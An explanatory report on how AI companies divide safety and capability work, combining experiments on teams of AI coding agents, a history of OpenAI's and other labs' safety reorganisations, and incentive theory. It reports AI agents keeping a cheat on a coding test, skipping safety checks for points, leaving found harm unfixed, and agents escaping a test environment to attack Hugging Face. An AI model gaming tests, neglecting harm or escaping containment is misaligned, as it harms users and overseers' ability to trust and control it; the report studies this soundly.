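Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a shared duty to the others. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s. In a team of coders, each may leave it to the others to run the finished program, so nobody discovers that it sends sick patients home. A coder who does discover this may decide that another coder should fix it.

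To look for these failures, Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview tested less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix what they found. Naming a safety lead made teams behave more like single agents in all three respects.

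A mediation analysis estimated how much of the gap these behaviours could explain. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher on average than a standard team on the sepsis task. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. The three behaviours therefore accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They also accounted for 76 percent of the safety lead's benefit but only 6 percent of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document worked instead by making each coder's own decisions more cautious.

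Finding harm helped little unless agents also tried to fix it. For a given model and arrangement, the estimates imply that runs in which agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it scored about 28 points higher than runs in which nobody tested. Runs in which agents found harm but did not try to fix it scored 8 points lower than runs in which nobody tested, presumably because their programs had more problems to begin with.

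This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison of remedies. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, but they could only observe whether agents tested and fixed the program. A manager that wrote careful instructions might have led to both more testing and a safer program, even if the testing had no effect. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

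On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16 percent of the gap, and that result was just short of statistical significance. Standard teams found harm in about 7 percent of runs, compared with 27 percent on the sepsis task. Teams of Mythos Preview never found harm, yet that model had the smallest gap. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results but explains little of the news results.

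### Failing to notice

An agent that ignores a problem may have decided to leave it to others, or may never have noticed it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several companies on tasks that included needs that nobody was assigned to meet. In one task, a supplier warned a purchasing team that prices would rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave had a large order planned for that day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the warning four times but protected only its own orders from the increase.

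In a closer study of six models, the agent had not noticed the need to act in 88 of 91 failures. When agents did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of the models took the initiative in 92 percent of runs on a quiet working day but 72 percent on a busy one. If agents in a research team behave the same way, they will miss the most problems just before a release, when everyone has their own work to finish. A safety lead may help mainly because its job is to look for problems.

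Wu and colleagues also had leading models take over projects in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. The leading models failed in 56 of 165 coding runs, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final code. In many cases, the leading model had pointed out the cheat but kept it anyway.

Agents can also defer to colleagues who are wrong. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated colleagues supported a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on software problems fell from 100 to 23 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deferred. The experiment measured conformity and did not give agents separate duties, but it suggests that peer review could work differently with models from different companies.

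### Whether agents respond to rewards

The agents in the sepsis and news tasks could not gain or lose rewards of their own. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave agents points for their choices. The design followed Holmström's theory of teams whose members bear the full burden of their effort but receive only part of the benefit.

In the game, each of two agents has to choose between several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it has to pay a fee and give up an easy task worth 0.35 points. In one version, Malenfant controlled the partner's behaviour so that a check always earned the team 1 point and skipping it earned nothing. If the fee is 0.10, an agent that checks gives up 0.45 points. The check is always good for the team, but the agent gains only if its share of the team's point is more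 than 45 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never checked when it would lose 0.05 points overall by doing so, and always checked when it would gain 0.05. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved similarly. But Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 percent of the decisions where it would lose points by checking, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 percent. Both models understood the payoffs, and sometimes gave protecting the other agent as their reason. They resembled the researcher in the earlier examples who does safety work without a bonus, but this apparent concern depended on the set-up. When Fable 5 played the whole game with a partner that made its own choices, it checked in 56 percent of cases when there was no fee for checking and in none when the fee was 0.40.

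Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, counting only the team's score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the rate of checking fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent, and when the least attractive option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. A manager who saw only the original scores would have wrongly concluded that the team had become safer.

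Agents may also put less effort into a shared duty if they expect others to do more. In a game where agents contribute to a common pool, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) finds that most models gave less when their partners were more generous. However, points in a game differ from pay because an agent can't spend them or build a career on them, and it may pursue them only because it was instructed to.

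### One owner with the power to act

These experiments do not clearly favour either separating or combining capability and safety work. A single agent that did everything, the purest form of combination, did well. Most teams with both a safety lead and a safety document also did well, although a lead is a kind of specialist. Separate reviewers were unreliable, and so was making every coder responsible for safety.

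The lead had both responsibility for the system's safety and the power to change it, a combination missing from the arrangements that failed. When every coder was responsible, each was allowed to fix any part of the system, but no single coder had to make sure that it was safe. When coders had to report problems to the manager, the manager was responsible but could not edit the files itself and had to rely on others to notice and report the harm. The results suggest that a company should give one person clear ownership of a system's safety and the authority to act on it. The safety specialist inside a capability team described earlier would then need the power to change her colleagues' work as well as a seat at the team's meetings. Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary responsibility and power independently for the same agent, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

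A safety lead with access to everything could also break a working system or exceed its authority. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that an agent should keep to its assigned work even when nothing prevents it from touching a colleague's files. A company should therefore state what the lead may change and record the lead's actions.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Wu and colleagues tested a wider range and found that other companies' agents also miss problems, but their study doesn't show that a safety lead would help those agents. Real incidents add some support for the general concern. Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety of individual agents often fails to carry over to groups. The agents in the experiments had no salaries, promotions or outside offers, so the results can't show whether a strong capability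 bonus would tempt a human safety lead to neglect her duties.

The goals also conflicted more sharply than usual. Researchers at an AI company can sometimes make a model both safer and more useful, but the sepsis task provides no evidence on whether a lead would find such improvements. The project was also small enough for one agent to build and test alone. A frontier model is too large for that, so a company would have to divide the work, and an experiment with nine agents can't show how large a project one safety lead could oversee.

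## How have AI companies organised the two kinds of work?

Every company that builds a frontier model has to decide who works on its safety, whom those people report to, and who can hold back a launch. A company can separate safety and capability work in one of these respects and combine them in another. For example, a researcher might work only on safety but report to the executive responsible for the next model. OpenAI has tried several such arrangements since 2023.

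### A separate team with its own budget

When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave safety its own staff, research problem and compute budget. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team. OpenAI pledged it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. A fixed share should protect a safety team when chips are scarce and other teams can show results sooner.

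A fifth of the compute a company has secured by one date can be a much smaller share of what it uses later. Suppose a company has secured 100 units and promises a team 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If the company uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, the team gets 5 percent of the total in the first year and only 0.6 percent in the fourth, even though the company has kept its promise. So the reported share of 1 to 2 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

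The growth of OpenAI's compute probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the team lasted less than a year. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

His broader complaint was about the company's priorities and safety culture, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and moved its remaining members into wider research. Less than ten days later, according to Fortune (2024), the company announced a new safety committee and said it was already training its next frontier model.

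OpenAI merged some of its safety research with its other research and created a separate body to review safety. These moves are compatible, because reviewers need more distance from a launch than researchers do. The merger was riskier for the Superalignment team's research, because no current product needed it.

Many of the people who did such research left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune that of roughly 30 staff who had been working on AGI safety, only about 16 remained. He didn't think the others had coordinated their departures, which he described as "people sort of individually giving up". If his estimate is right, OpenAI lost almost half of this group within months.

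### Smaller teams and unclear leadership

OpenAI later closed two smaller teams whose work differed from Superalignment's. One of them, the AGI Readiness team, advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. It closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that part of its work would go to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, described the closure as part of a continuing shift away from the company's original mission.

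Fortune also reported that Brundage was one of several people at OpenAI who had faced problems publishing their research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Separating safety staff from capability work does not make them independent of the company, because a team like AGI Readiness may have no capability work to do and no launch to prepare but still need permission to publish its findings.

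OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The closure is weak evidence that OpenAI was doing less technical safety research. Although Gizmodo called the team Superalignment's apparent successor, seven people promoting that mission could hardly have replaced a technical research team.

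OpenAI still had separate groups to assess dangerous models. Its Preparedness team studied catastrophic risks, and its Safety Advisory Group considered whether the company's safeguards were good enough. It was sometimes unclear who led this work. In spring 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had led the advisory group for two months and was in effect heading all of the company's safety governance. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so closed off from one another that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

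A week before that article, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. When asked about this, the spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its written policy on catastrophic risks. A written policy can't make up for a lack of testing time, and staff can't easily object to a broken promise if they don't know the company made it.

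### Safety and research under one executive

In March 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. Safety staff may get more attention from a manager with fewer other duties, but they lose direct access to the person who can overrule everyone else.

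A larger change followed in July. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, according to Zeff, a reporter at Wired. Glaese, already vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

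Chen gave speed as a reason for the change. OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them after shorter cycles, which he said had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired, he said safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

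Faster releases are a good reason to involve safety staff before the training run ends. But they also mean that researchers spend more of the year close to a deadline, which is when the case for separating safety work from capability work is strongest.

OpenAI's new arrangement partly separated the two kinds of work and partly combined them. The safety staff kept their own teams, so the change did not require them to divide their hours between safety and capability work. Instead, Glaese, who was responsible for both, had to handle the conflict between them. If each side had its own executive, a disagreement over a launch would probably reach someone above both executives. An executive who runs both sides can settle it herself, which is quicker but gives the company's leaders less chance to hear the losing argument.

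Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Heidecke had worked on both training methods and tests for dangerous capabilities. The training methods are best developed alongside the researchers who build the model, but the tests could be less useful if the person in charge of them also wants the model to pass.

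Glaese's background may reduce this risk. As a former head of alignment, she might resemble the safety-leaning research head in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model, whose own preferences offset a bonus that favours capability. But outsiders don't know how strongly she leans towards safety or how OpenAI rewards her.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, Glaese wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, feared that METR would get too little access. Protecting trade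 secrets and investigating an attack are both reasonable aims, and an executive responsible for research and safety, as Glaese was, has to weigh them against each other.

### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

Engadget noted in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness when it announced the July reorganisation. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the summary of the newspaper's account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for different risks, such as biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the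 public.

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain as head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original claim and said that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

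In both accounts, senior specialists take charge of particular risks. The accounts differ on whether those specialists still form one team, which could matter for risks that span subjects. Suppose a cyber specialist finds that a model can steal files from a laboratory, and a biology specialist finds that the same model can plan a dangerous experiment only if it has unpublished data. The combination could be catastrophic even if neither result seems so on its own.

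Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks together. According to OpenAI, Jain can see them together because all the specialists report to her. But she is also responsible for the rest of safety, so she may have less time for this than a head of preparedness would. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the specialists still meet, test models together and write a joint assessment than from knowing whether OpenAI still calls them a team.

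### Changes late in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI also broke up a specialist team that did not work on safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that robotics research moved to Chen's organisation, while applied robotics and hardware moved to a group led by Greg Brockman, the company's president. OpenAI said that its general-purpose models could handle robotics tasks without a separate team, and that the change was meant to speed up progress.

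OpenAI's practice of merging specialist teams into larger groups thus extends beyond safety, which makes it less likely that each closure of a safety team was a response to that team's findings. But the reason OpenAI gave for the robotics change does not apply to safety work, because a better general model may reduce the need for robotics specialists while giving safety staff more to check. GPT-5.6, launched in the same week as the July reorganisation, was OpenAI's most capable model yet at long coding tasks. According to OpenAI, it also showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

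The same month, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called their access too narrow. The assessors add an outside check, but Glaese is responsible for both research and safety with or without them.

### Anthropic's specialists

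Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and Scripps News notes that they cited concerns about governance when they left. Anthropic trains frontier models, and it has long argued that this helps its safety research because some dangers, and some methods of dealing with them, appear only in very capable models. But training these models also makes Anthropic another competitor in the race that makes those dangers more urgent.

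This argument supports doing both kinds of work in the same company, but not necessarily having the same people do both. Anthropic has specialised safety teams. Safety researchers there report to Leike, who joined after leaving OpenAI. One is Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she moved to Anthropic's alignment team, which studies risks from AI models.

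Anthropic also had a safeguards research group, which Mrinank Sharma led until he resigned in February 2026. In his public letter, he suggested that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's values really guided its actions. His criticism resembles Leike's criticism of another company. Such complaints can evidently arise even at a company with specialised teams and a founding commitment to safety.

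In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Only part of this is safety work as this report uses the term, since a more reliable service is also a more useful product. A transfer like this can quickly increase the amount of protective work without changing who is in charge of it. The increase may not last if the engineers expect their next promotion to depend on product launches, because they would have good reason to return to product work soon.

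### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a mixed arrangement in 2024. Its AI safety and alignment organisation, led by Anca Dragan, included one group that worked on the safety of Gemini models and another that studied risks from future AGI. The Gemini group needed to work closely with the people training those models. The AGI group's work was more like Superalignment's. Google may have changed these groups since.

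Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to its generative AI product group. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its main products and technologies. Chen gave a similar reason for OpenAI's reorganisation almost three years later. Meta has since put new leaders in charge of its AI development, so the 2023 change is weak evidence of whom its safety staff report to in late 2026.

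Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has reportedly said that safety is everyone's job there rather than a separate department's. Former employees quoted in the press in early 2026 said the company had no functioning safety organisation. These descriptions may be compatible, because if safety is part of everyone's job but nobody has time set aside for it or the authority to delay a launch, an employee could reasonably conclude that nobody is doing it.

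In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, making every AI coder responsible for safety did not work reliably, which gives some reason to doubt Musk's approach. People may behave differently from AI coders, especially if their manager notices and rewards safety work. Scripps News mentions a backlash against xAI's chatbot, Grok, for producing explicit and antisemitic content shortly after product updates. Poor testing could explain this, but OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot flatter users, got past both specialist safety evaluations and hands-on testing.

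The table orders these arrangements roughly from most separate to most combined. The rows describe different years, so the order does not rank the companies as they are today.

| Company and period | Who does the safety work | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A dedicated research team with a promised share of compute, alongside other safety staff | Separate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Dedicated alignment and safeguards staff; some product engineers moved to protective work | Mostly separate |
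| Google DeepMind, 2024 | One safety group for Gemini and another for future AGI | Mostly separate, with some staff close to model training |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Dedicated safety teams under an executive who also runs research | In between |
| Meta, after its 2023 reorganisation | Many former Responsible AI staff inside a product group | Mostly combined |
| xAI, as Musk describes it | Everyone | Combined |

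### Why these histories cannot show which design works

Comparing the companies' safety records with their positions in the table can't reliably show the effect of reporting lines, because OpenAI changed much more than those in 2026. It was releasing models faster and preparing for an IPO, its chief executive had handed over responsibility for safety, and several senior people left. If its models become safer or more dangerous over the next year, any of these changes could be responsible.

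The Hugging Face attack came before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, so the break-up cannot have caused it. The reorganisation under Glaese happened in the same month as the attack, so it could hardly have changed much about how OpenAI built or tested the models by then. An attack a year later would be harder to interpret, because both the reorganisation and other changes would have had time to affect the models.

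Companies may also reorganise because they already have a safety problem. Chen said that the demands on safety were increasing. If companies under such pressure are more likely to merge safety with research, merged teams will tend to have worse safety records even if merging helps. A company that has just had a serious failure might instead set up a separate team, which would then look less effective than it was.

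Serious incidents are also too rare for a simple comparison of arrangements. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident each year under one arrangement and a 20 percent chance under another, and tries each for two years. The more dangerous arrangement will have more years with an incident only 30 percent of the time, the two will tie 58 percent of the time, and the safer one will look worse 12 percent of the time. A real comparison would be even less reliable, because companies don't disclose every incident and the models change from year to year.

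Departures are easier to observe, and Lawfare argues that they can be informative. If Leike and others who left OpenAI sincerely believed that AI was extremely dangerous, they gave up perhaps the best opportunity to reduce that danger. Lawfare argues that they would have done this only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. Lawfare also considers less alarming explanations, such as that they were insincere or that OpenAI no longer needed the team.

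Lawfare's argument is weaker if a researcher can continue the same work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic. He might have left because Anthropic offered better conditions, even if OpenAI still did a lot of safety work. His departure is good evidence that he was dissatisfied with OpenAI's priorities, especially since he explained why in public. It is much weaker evidence that a separate safety team was the wrong design, because he complained that the company had not supported the team enough.

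People described as leaving over safety may also object to different things. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the same month that Sharma left Anthropic, feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to influence users through what they had confided to the chatbot. No arrangement of safety teams would have met her objection if the company's leaders were determined to sell advertising.

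Other departures may have had little to do with safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among those who left OpenAI that summer. But the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also gave up their posts within about a month. One unnamed source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, while Brockman publicly described the changes as a shift in corporate focus. To tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually often, an outsider would need to compare their departure rate with that of capability researchers at the same company and know how many people had joined.

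Safety staff who stay and succeed attract much less attention. If one of Jain's specialists persuades a training team to remove a dangerous set of files, the only visible result may be that the model comes out a week late. The specialist and a few colleagues would know why, but a journalist counting resignations and incidents would have nothing to report.

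## How can pay, promotion and targets reward work that is hard to measure?

If a specialist delays a launch to have dangerous files removed, what happens to her pay and prospects afterwards will partly determine whether she speaks up again. A company that can't measure her work exactly can still encourage it by paying less for the work that competes with it, asking people who know her work to judge it, rewarding her whole team, or making launches depend on safety.

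### Weaker rewards for capability results

A lab can pay less for capability results without measuring safety work. In the earlier example with m and γ both at 0.5, halving the bonus rate from 1 brought back some safety work but cut the researcher's capability effort by two-thirds. A rival that still paid the full rate might also hire her away.

Some firms have dropped a reward after seeing the harm it did. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and California officials prepared to close the shops in their state. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

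A weaker bonus limits this kind of damage, but it doesn't get neglected work done. A simplified version of Baker and colleagues' model shows why. Each unit of a researcher's effort is worth 1 to the company, and she would need e²/2 to compensate her for e units in a year, so the ideal is one unit a year. In half of all years, which she can identify but the company can't, her coding score rises by 2 points for each unit of effort. In the other half, her score doesn't move, though her work is just as useful.

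If the company pays her 1 per point, she puts in two units of work in the easy years and none in the others. Those two units cost as much as they are worth, so the bonus produces no net gain. At 0.5 per point, she puts in the ideal amount in the easy years but still nothing in the others. The gain then averages 0.25 a year, the most the company can achieve with this score. It would be twice as large if she put in the ideal amount every year.

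### Promises that no court can enforce

A manager who knows the researcher's work can often tell that she had a useful year even though the score did not change, so the company can promise her a bonus based on the manager's judgement. Employers do this even when they have good figures. Investment banks can measure a trader's results every day, yet Baker and colleagues note that a significant part of a trader's pay is a bonus based on judgement.

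Like the relational contracts described earlier, this promise holds only while the relationship is worth more to the company than the bonus. If the company breaks its word, it has to go back to paying for scores. It will therefore pay a promised bonus B only if

B ≤ (V₁ − V₀)/r

where V₁ is its yearly profit while staff trust it, V₀ is its yearly profit once they don't, and r is a discount rate, which is higher if the relationship may end soon.

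Suppose the company in the example promises the researcher 1 for each unit of useful work, regardless of the score. She does one unit every year, for a gain of 0.5, and the company sets her salary so that it keeps this gain. At the end of each year it owes her 1. Breaking the promise would save the company that 1, but it would then have only the score-based bonus to rely on, and its gain would fall to 0.25 a year. If it discounts future money at 5 percent a year and the relationship has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, the future loss is worth 1.5 today, so the company pays. If the chance of ending is 20 percent, the loss is worth only 0.8, and the company is better off breaking the promise. A researcher who foresees this won't do the extra work.

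The relationship in this sense can continue after a researcher leaves. Baker and colleagues point out that the company could deal with a new worker every year, provided each one learns how it treated the others. Workers will find this harder to learn if the company keeps pay decisions secret or often moves safety staff to new managers.

A better test can also give the company a reason to break its promise. Suppose the company improves its coding test, so that a unit of effort adds 1.5 points in the easy years and 0.5 in the hard ones. Paying for scores alone would now produce a gain of 0.4 a year, so the company would lose only 0.1 a year by breaking its promise. Even with a 10 percent chance of an ending, that loss is worth 0.6 today, less than the 1 it owes. If the company goes back to paying for scores alone, the better test will have reduced its gain from 0.5 to 0.4 a year. An AI company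 whose coding tests keep improving could lose its informal rewards for careful work in the same way.

The effect reverses if the company couldn't profitably employ people on scores alone. A better score then makes the relationship more valuable without giving the company a good fallback, so it can promise more. Baker and colleagues think this helps to explain Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay at a set rate per item and the other half as a year-end bonus based on their supervisors' opinions of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to about twice the company's net income, so it was strongly tempted to keep the money. But the workforce was more than twice as productive as the industry average, and the company would have lost a great deal if its workers had stopped trusting it.

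When a company's prospects get worse, it has less to lose by breaking its word. Baker and colleagues describe how IBM, facing lower profits in the early 1990s, abandoned its policy of lifetime employment and began to judge its business units by revenue, profit and similar figures. If an AI company's growth slowed, informal rewards for safety might disappear around the time its leaders felt most pressure to launch. *Performance Measure Congruity* extends the model to jobs with several tasks and also finds that rewards based on judgement are not always credible.

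A manager can also use judgement to correct a score instead of replacing it. With the improved coding test, the company would ideally pay 0.67 per point in an easy year and 2 per point in a hard one, so that a unit of effort always earned 1. It could guarantee 0.67 per point and let the manager add a supplement of up to 1.33. The manager might withhold the supplement from a researcher who raised her score by skipping checks. But the company would be most tempted to break its promise in a hard year, when it owed the largest supplement.

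A promise of promotion can be easier to believe than a promise of money. In several models that Baker and colleagues cite, a company promotes good people even if it doesn't care about its reputation, because they are more valuable in a higher job. This motive helps reward safety work only if the higher job calls for the same skills. A company that wanted a careful auditor to run all its audits would have a reason to promote her beyond keeping its promise. If the next job up mainly involved managing launches, the company might prefer someone else, even if her manager had promised her the job.

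### Favouritism and lobbying

When a manager's opinion affects pay, people have a reason to influence it. Baker and colleagues expect workers to concentrate on whatever their supervisor likes, even when it adds little to the company's value. If a head of safety enjoys dramatic demonstrations of jailbreaks, her staff will produce more of them and fewer dull checks. They may also lobby her through presentations and private meetings, which take time away from the work. And if only she has seen the work, nobody else can tell whether a good rating reflects its quality or a friendship.

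One remedy is to have several people judge the work. Universities have committees of senior academics decide promotions, since it is hard for a candidate to please every member without doing good work. In the model, the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + v), where v measures how unevenly a judgement responds to useful work. If v is 1 for one manager, the best rate is 0.5. If four judges have equally large but unrelated biases, averaging their opinions cuts v to 0.25 and raises the best rate to 0.8. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias they share. If all four admire quick launches, they will undervalue a researcher who delays one, just as a single manager would.

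Colleagues often see more of a researcher's safety work than her manager does, such as checking someone else's test set-up. But they may trade favourable reviews or mark down a rival. The risk of marking down rivals is greater with a bonus pool, in which, as Baldenius and Glover describe it, the employer commits to a total amount and uses judgement only to divide it. The company can't save money by claiming that everyone did badly, so it isn't tempted to break its promise. However, every extra dollar for one member comes from the others, so each has more reason to lobby.

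Judging people's work also gets harder as an organisation grows. Baker and colleagues retell a teaching case about a composite law firm whose three founders divided the profits as they saw fit while it was small. The founders knew everyone's work, so they could usually win over partners who complained. After the firm expanded into many fields of law, an elected committee of seven took over and adopted guidelines based on figures such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee refused to fix a weight for each figure because it feared that partners would tailor their work to the formula, and partners then demanded something more objective. An AI company that doubles its staff in a year could come under the same pressure to judge people by what is easy to count.

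### Rewards for a whole team

A team reward avoids the need to judge individuals and gives people a reason to help one another. Its main weakness is free riding, in which people leave the work to colleagues because they receive only part of the benefit of their own effort. Suppose ten researchers share their total output equally. Each produces one unit of output per unit of effort, and finds e units of effort as unpleasant as losing e²/2 units of output. An extra unit of effort earns the person who makes it only 0.1 units of output, so each puts in 0.1 units of effort instead of the 1 unit that would be best for the group.

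If a company can reward only a team's joint output, no way of dividing that output among the members leads everyone to put in the efficient amount of effort, a general result that Georgiadis attributes to a 1982 paper by Holmström. In a team of ten, the company could instead pay every member the full value of each unit that anyone produced, and recover the money through lower salaries. But it would then owe ten times what each unit was worth, so it would gain when the team produced less, and each researcher's pay would depend on the luck of all ten.

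Under equal rewards, people may also skip work because they expect their colleagues to skip it. Suppose two researchers share a safety check, and each will do their half only if it raises their expected bonus by at least 1. The check succeeds for certain if both do their halves, half the time if one does, and a quarter of the time if neither does. A bonus of 2 each for success is just enough to make one researcher do her half if she expects her colleague to do his. If she expects him to skip it, her work adds only 0.5 to her expected bonus, so she skips hers too. A bonus of slightly more than 4 would make her do the work whatever she expected of him, and he would then need only 2 because he could expect her to do her half. Georgiadis cites a 2004 result by Winter that, when each person's effort makes the others' more effective, as it does here, the cheapest scheme that reliably gets everyone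 to work gives identical people different rewards.

This gives a company a reason to make one person's stake in safety larger than everyone else's. Similarly, in the experiments with AI coders, naming one safety lead worked better than making all eight coders responsible. But the theory applies only if the team's result reflects safety. If the team's reward depends on a coding score, sharing the reward among the members won't make any of them do more safety work.

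### Shares in the company

Equity rewards employees for the results of the whole company, the largest team, so free riding is at its worst. If a researcher owns a hundred-thousandth of a company and does a week of safety work worth $1 million to its shareholders, her shares gain $10. Baker and colleagues say that a share price may usefully measure a chief executive's contribution but is typically an extremely noisy measure of what lower-level employees contribute.

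Giving a researcher more company shares would strengthen her incentive, though perhaps in the wrong direction. Investors who value a company for its models' capabilities can see a better benchmark score within hours, but may never hear of an accident that a safety team prevented. A researcher who delays a launch could therefore lower the value of her own shares and her colleagues'.

The value of shares also doesn't reflect harm to other people. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a risky launch has a 90 percent chance of raising its value to 130 and a 10 percent chance of destroying it. Its expected value after the launch is 117, so shareholders gain 17 on average. If failure would also do 500 of harm to the public, the public's expected loss is 50. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so they would still want the launch.

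Equity does reward safety work that protects the company's own value, for example by preventing a fault that would drive away customers. A rule against selling shares for five years would extend this incentive to harms that take time to appear. But even staff who never sold their shares would bear none of the 500.

### Google's error budgets

A company can also reward safety with permission to launch, which capability researchers already want. Google rewards the reliability of its online services this way. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's guide to running such services, explains that the company judges product developers largely on how fast they release new code, and reliability engineers on whether the service keeps working, which gives the engineers a reason to resist changes. Each side also knows things the other doesn't, and the outcome used to depend on who negotiated better.

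An error budget gives both sides the same figure to watch. Product managers set a target, such as 99.9 percent availability, and an independent monitoring system measures the service's actual availability. The remaining 0.1 percent is the budget, which comes to 43.2 minutes over 30 days, according to Google's *Availability Table*.

Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes on day 3. The team has 13.2 minutes of its budget left and can keep releasing. On day 10 another release takes the service down for 15 minutes. The total is now 45 minutes, which exceeds the budget, so releases stop. If the company counts the last 30 days, the team has to wait until day 33, when the first failure drops out of the count. If it counts by calendar month, the budget resets when the month ends. Google Cloud (2018) points out that with a monthly reset, exceeding the budget on day 1 stops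 releases for the whole month, while exceeding it on day 28 may hardly delay them.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets rules for an imaginary game service. If the service has a 99.9 percent target and receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests. If it exceeds that budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Halting changes makes sense because they cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget leads to a written review, which must include at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

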